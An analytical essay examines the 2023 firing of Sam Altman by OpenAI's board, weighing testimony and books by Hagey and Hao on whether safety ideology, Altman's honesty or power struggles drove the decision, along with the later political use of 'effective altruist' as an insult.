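Toner testified that Altman resisted board oversight, in addition to her complaints about his honesty, according to Fortune. She also had a personal grievance, since Altman had tried to remove her. Sutskever's deposition offers one piece of evidence that her views on safety affected what she wanted for OpenAI. He said that on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was "very unhappy about it", but the other directors were much more supportive and, as he recalled, Toner was the most supportive. He did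 not know whether she or Anthropic had approached the other first, and the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. The episode suggests that Toner would have accepted Anthropic's leaders running OpenAI. It is weaker evidence of why she had voted to fire Altman, because by then the board urgently needed someone to run the company.

McCauley gave the fullest explanation of how oversight and safety were connected. In testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), she listed "buckets of concerns": lies, resistance to oversight, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the board. She said there were "repeated crisis events" and that others at the company had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty. She doubted that the nonprofit board was really overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". CryptoRank reports that she also accused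 Altman of lying to another director about her intentions. Her own accusation supports Hagey's version of the misquotation.

D'Angelo's reasons are the hardest to establish. Sutskever thought it was most likely D'Angelo who asked him for the memo, and recalled him asking about screenshots, which suggests he wanted proof before acting. D'Angelo stayed on the board, which announced after the WilmerHale review that it had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. If he had voted to fire Altman to slow OpenAI down, it would be odd for him to endorse Altman's return to the board four months later, though he may have accepted that the attempt had failed.

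Sutskever told the three other directors that he thought they should fire Altman. He resented the conflicting promises about who would direct research, and he believed Altman was damaging the company. The radio station 97.9 WEVE reported that at the trial he called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal" and counted safe AGI among those goals. He therefore connected Altman's behaviour to safety, but he thought it would have been bad for any ambitious project. Three days after the firing, he reversed his position and signed the employees' letter. He testified that he signed it to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, which fits his concern for the company. Like D'Angelo, he had no clear tie to effective altruism.

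### "Consistent with the mission"

One remark by Toner did the most to make the directors look like zealots. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he remembered Toner telling employees that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. He said he did, but he described a meeting between the board and the executive team. The executives had said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent, and Sutskever recalled that she put it "even more directly than that".

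Toner was answering a threat, and her point was about what the directors owed and to whom. In its charter, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI pledged to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, to put safety research first and to avoid a race that could lead to cutting corners. The charter also contained what Amodei called the merge-and-assist clause, under which OpenAI might stop competing with another company and start helping it. Under such a charter the company is a means to an end, so Toner was right that the mission could, in principle, require OpenAI to give way.

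Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which he would agree with her, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no. If OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft would probably have hired most of its researchers, and they would have continued the same work without a nonprofit board overseeing them. It is hard to see how that would have helped the mission. The remark was also a terrible thing to say to people whose jobs were at risk, and the employees quoted it against the board in their letter of 20 November.

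### What kind of company the directors governed

Matt Levine, a finance columnist at Bloomberg, argued that the directors had misjudged what kind of company they governed. They had full formal control of OpenAI, but it depended on Microsoft's money and on employees who could leave, so the directors had power only as long as Microsoft and the employees accepted their decisions.

Later evidence supports him on what the directors expected. WilmerHale found that the directors thought firing Altman would ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise OpenAI. Hagey's excerpt describes Sutskever as astounded by the reaction because he had expected employees to cheer. Sutskever corrected this in his deposition, saying he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. He also said he had not spoken to Hagey for the article, so her description of his state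 of mind presumably came from someone else.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, offers a reply to Levine. He told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners, that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of its directors' most important tasks, and that it is appropriate for them to dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it needed none. Schizer said a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was giving an opinion on facts that Molo had yet to prove. But his description of directors' duties is the ordinary one. On this view, the directors understood what kind of organisation they governed, while the investors and employees did not.

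Schizer and Levine can both be right, because Schizer is arguing about what the directors were entitled to do and Levine about what they could do in practice. But Levine's explanation makes the board's defeat sound more inevitable than it was. The directors said almost nothing about their reasons, while McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". In Hagey's account, Murati and other executives gave the board 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise. The directors stayed quiet largely to protect Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence. They had not explained the firing even to her, although they had just asked her to run the company.

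## Whether Hagey presents a fight between safety and acceleration

Hagey opens with a fight about AI safety but does not present it as the main reason for Altman's firing. Both *The Optimist* and her *Journal* excerpt begin at a dinner in Los Angeles, days before the board fired him. At the dinner, Peter Thiel told Altman that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company" to believe in AI catastrophe. Thiel, who had funded Yudkowsky years earlier, said that effective altruists had taken over OpenAI and that "the safety people" would destroy it.

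The unsigned summary on Doria's website describes Altman as slightly dismissive of the warning, sure that he had already dealt with the dissidents who once worried him. Meanwhile, the directors were meeting by video to plan his removal. Hagey uses the contrast for suspense. The dinner also lets her introduce Yudkowsky and the effective altruists, whose ideas explain part of what follows, before readers meet the board. OpenAI's founders put a nonprofit in charge because they feared what powerful AI might do and who might control it. Without that fear, OpenAI would probably have had an ordinary board that answered to investors.

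That explains why the board had the power to fire Altman. According to the summary, Hagey writes in the same prologue that the directors used it because they objected to how much power he had gathered, and that AI safety in the abstract was not their main concern. Altman dominated the company without a controlling stake, even though its design was supposed to stop any founder from becoming untouchable.

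### Mowshowitz's objection to the dinner scene

Zvi Mowshowitz calls Hagey's excerpt by far the best-researched account of the firing, and he doesn't doubt that Thiel made the remarks she reports. But he objects to where she put them. Readers see Thiel predict that the safety people will wreck the company, then see its directors fire the chief executive, so the prediction seems to have come true. Only those who keep reading learn that Hagey gives other reasons for the firing.

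Mowshowitz thinks Thiel's story was wrong throughout. He says effective altruists had not taken over OpenAI, and far fewer than half the company shared Yudkowsky's beliefs. He argues that Altman and his allies threatened to destroy OpenAI and that the directors gave way to save it. That last claim is too kind to the board, since Toner had told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. But the directors did accept a deal that kept OpenAI intact and removed most of them from the board. Mowshowitz fears that AI could kill everyone, so he has a stake in defending others who share that fear.

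The best defence of the scene is that it shows what people around Altman feared. That same week, OpenAI executives were discussing on Slack how to avoid looking like effective altruists. If Altman's friends were telling him that a sect had captured his company, it is easier to see why he treated Toner's paper as grounds for getting rid of her. Mowshowitz largely grants this.

The defence is only partly convincing. Altman's quarrel with Toner began before the dinner, and he shrugged off the warning about effective altruists, so he does not seem to have been panicking about them. The scene is good evidence of what Thiel believed but weaker evidence of why Altman acted as he did.

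*Wired*'s introduction to its excerpt from the book says that apocalyptic subcultures played a role in Altman's ouster. This is loosely true, since two of the directors came from circles that took existential risk seriously, but it encourages the reading that Mowshowitz complains about. The excerpt covers the older history, so someone who read only that would not have seen Hagey's list of other reasons for the ouster.

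Not all reviewers read the book the way Mowshowitz feared. Transformer's *Book Review*, published the day before the book came out, asks whether the firing was "an effective altruist plot" and concludes that Hagey's reporting points to Altman's dishonesty. The Washington Free Beacon's reviewer borrows Thiel's language to describe a "binary split" between doomsayers and people like Altman, but applies this to the AI world in general, not to the firing. The Dossier's *Book Review* comes closest to what Mowshowitz feared. The reviewer finished the book worried about the "hard-charging political ambitions" of effective altruism and calls the movement a rebranding of socialism, which is an odd description because tech billionaires fund it. The review also asks readers to check its facts before citing them.

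### The backlash of November 2023

Thiel's story was common by the time Hagey published hers. Over the weekend of the firing, Vinod Khosla, who describes himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, wrote an essay for The Information blaming the decision on the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism.'" He said it could have set back free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also mocked Toner's job title. Khosla had money at stake, and his essay is as much an argument that boards should defer to founders as an argument about AI.

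Journalists offered similar explanations. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* said that "none of it makes sense" without the ideology, and linked all the remaining directors to effective altruism. Semafor was more careful and linked only three. Fortune (2023) named only Toner and McCauley, and said it was unclear whether Sutskever belonged to the movement. It still compared the affair to the collapse of FTX, which was an especially damaging comparison for effective altruists that month.

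The board's silence left room for all this. Altman ran what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" from his house, and his advisers built a public case for his return while the directors said nothing, according to the *New Yorker* investigation by Farrow and Marantz that Mowshowitz quotes. One of those advisers, the crisis-communications manager Chris Lehane, has insisted that rogue effective altruists orchestrated a coup. But people who blamed the movement may not all have got the idea from Altman's advisers. Toner's and McCauley's ties to it were real and easy to look up, and for several days nobody offered a better explanation.

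The *Journal* article that Hagey wrote with Seetharaman and Jin that month had the phrase "battle royale over the future of artificial intelligence" in its headline. The headline of her March 2025 excerpt had "secrets and misdirection". Editors usually write headlines, but these two fairly reflect how the emphasis changed. In 2023 the *Journal* presented a dispute between camps, reporting on Toner's paper and on the executives' fear of the effective altruist label. By 2025 Hagey could describe Sutskever's file, Murati's complaints and the false statement about McCauley. In this later account, as Transformer points out, Murati and Sutskever set the firing in motion, not the outside directors who had been widely blamed. Toner's paper now mattered mostly because of what Altman told Sutskever about it.

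Hagey also gave a financial explanation of why employees sided with Altman. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $90 billion, and "were looking at millions of dollars each", she said in an interview that TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit* summarises. They thought their shares would be worthless without him. Many may also have liked working for Altman, or been angry that the board would not explain itself. The employees' letter is therefore poor evidence that the 700 people who signed it favoured acceleration.

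### Karen Hao's Doomers and Boomers

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, published the same day as *The Optimist*, gives ideology a much larger role than Hagey's book does. Her chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025) describes the "Doomers", who fear that AI could devastate civilisation, and the "Boomers", who want to build and release it as fast as possible. The Boomers' creed, effective accelerationism, began largely as a joke at the expense of effective altruism. Hao writes that some people saw OpenAI as a "battleground" between the two groups, and that "the clash between these polarized ideologies" would threaten to tear the company apart.

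Hao also explains how a disagreement about AI could turn into a judgment of Altman's character. Several of the methods behind OpenAI's commercial success began as safety projects, including training models on people's ratings of their answers. Many Doomers felt that Altman had taken their work and used it for the opposite purpose. Executives who tell each person what he or she wants to hear are a familiar nuisance in Silicon Valley, but the habit looked like a danger to humanity to people who thought the executive might be building something that could kill everyone.

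This is a better case for the ideological explanation than anything Khosla or The Daily Beast offered, because it doesn't require the complaints about Altman to be a pretext. The directors could have fired him over candour, as they said, and cared so much about candour because of what they believed about AI. This explanation fits McCauley and Toner well but Murati badly, since her complaints were about how Altman ran the company and nobody has shown that she shared the Doomers' outlook.

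Hao's account of the firing is close to Hagey's, and they disagree more about the background than about the cause. Transformer's review finds that Hao corroborates virtually everything in *The Optimist*, and quotes Hao's "bottom line" that Altman, sometimes with Brockman, had manipulated and lied to people for years. The reviewer clearly shares the worry about AGI and dislikes Hao's dismissal of it, but still calls her reporting exemplary.

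Hao also sides with neither camp. She writes that both were "preaching from the same bible", since both treated AGI as close to inevitable and claimed the moral authority to control it. Her examples show that a single scale from safety to acceleration describes people poorly. She writes that Dario Amodei wanted to speed up the development of AI while holding back its adoption, and that colleagues could not agree on which side Altman was on.

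### The new board and the departures

The deal that ended the Blip removed Toner and McCauley from the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, also joined. In March 2024 Altman regained his seat and three new directors joined, all with long careers at large companies or foundations. The unsigned summary describes these changes as Altman making OpenAI look normal to investors, who would not keep putting billions into a company its board could upend in an afternoon.

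The summary also says Hagey writes bluntly that Altman would begin by removing the effective altruists. This wording is the summary's paraphrase, and the reviews in Transformer, the Washington Free Beacon and The Dossier do not repeat it, so it is not safe to quote as Hagey's own. It is roughly accurate as a description of the board. Members of the movement argued about the point in an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle*. One commenter objected to saying that the effective altruists were "out", because Summers had said he agreed with some of the movement's arguments. The original poster changed the title.

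Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, resigned in May 2024. The team's job was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. According to the summary of Hagey's account, OpenAI wanted Sutskever to stay and Altman later tried to lure him back, which suggests the company was not purging him. Leike said when he left that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

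Farrow and Marantz quantify Leike's complaint. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1% and 2%, and a researcher on the team said most of that was on the oldest machines. Researchers believed the company was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the promise had never been realistic. So Murati, who supplied much of the evidence against Altman, opposed the safety researchers on the question that mattered most to them.

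Mowshowitz calls the departures a purge. He points out that most of OpenAI's strongest alignment researchers left, and that Altman stopped talking about the worst risks. OpenAI's exit agreements also threatened departing employees with losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Transformer says Hagey was too quick to give Altman the last word on that scandal. But people who leave because they lost an argument about resources, or because they no longer trust the chief executive, have not been purged in the usual sense. "Removing the effective altruists" is an even less accurate description, since Sutskever had no clear tie to the movement.

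### The network in Washington

Hagey follows the conflict to Washington, where money linked to effective altruism had been paying for AI policy work. According to the summary, the organisations she covers include CSET, where Toner worked; RAND, where McCauley worked; the Horizon Institute; and the Center for AI Policy. The summary describes them as a "parallel power structure" that could shape how the US government thought about AI risk.

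Other reporters had found the same network. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reports that Open Philanthropy put hundreds of millions of dollars into think tanks and programmes that place staff in congressional offices and federal agencies. An anonymous biosecurity researcher called it "an epic infiltration". Grants and staff placements leave public records, so the network's existence is not in doubt. But "infiltration" is a harsher word than the evidence supports, because industries and foundations of every kind pay for policy staff in Washington. This network differed in how much of its money came from one funder with an unusual view of the future.

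OpenAI was also active in Washington. Altman had asked Congress for regulation, but he gave President Biden's executive order on AI a guarded welcome, and OpenAI later opposed California's AI safety bill. The summary describes this part of the book as a struggle between rival elite networks. The sides in Washington disagreed about how tightly the government should restrain AI companies, so the contest between safety and acceleration fits the policy debate much better than the boardroom conflict.

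### Hagey's later descriptions of the camps

In interviews, Hagey has mostly talked about structure and power. The notes to her first appearance on Keen On America mention a safety faction, but those are the show's words. On the same podcast in May 2025, she said the firing had shown that a for-profit company under a nonprofit "doesn't hold". She said that sooner or later "those two worlds are going to collide", and that the collision had nearly destroyed OpenAI. The company had given up a plan to end the nonprofit's control the day before, but she thought the same contradictions remained.

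Hagey described "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board" to TWiT. When a host asked what "safety" meant at OpenAI, she agreed that the word was slippery and recalled that Altman had once defined it as a world that was better off with AI than without it. Even the most enthusiastic accelerationist favours safety by that definition, so the word is of little use for sorting people into camps.

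Hagey's 2026 article *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* covers the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. It reports that Amodei had likened OpenAI and other competitors to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product, and had called Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump political group "evil". Anthropic's staff describe the strategy behind such remarks as presenting the company as the "healthy alternative". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, Hagey found plenty of evidence for the usual explanation, that Anthropic's founders left because OpenAI did not take safety seriously enough. She also found personal slights, power struggles and a sense of being overlooked, especially between Amodei and Brockman.

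That is much the same mixture as in her account of the firing, and Farrow and Marantz support it with an example. When OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft, Amodei's top safety demand was to protect the charter's merge-and-assist clause. As Mowshowitz quotes the story, Amodei then found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he does not remember this. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's representative on the board, objected that OpenAI's new for-profit structure undervalued the nonprofit, a separate dispute that had nothing to do with speed. According to notes from the time, he voted against the structure, but OpenAI's minutes record an abstention.

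### "Effective altruist" as a political insult

The label has since spread well beyond OpenAI's boardroom. In September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, argue that opponents of regulation use these attacks to discredit public worry about AI before it leads to legislation. They note that the movement is an easy target because its members are mostly young, white, male, highly educated and left-leaning.

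Khosla had used the label similarly in 2023, to dismiss a decision without discussing the reasons for it. But the sides have changed since then. A week before the article appeared, Altman joined Amodei in warning publicly about the dangers of advanced AI, and President Trump rejected an international slowdown. The fear is no longer limited to one movement, if it ever was. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

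*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for NPR, describes a range of competing ideologies and rejects the idea of two opposing sides. Some of the people who most want to stop AI now distrust effective altruists for the opposite of Thiel's reason. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to their machines.
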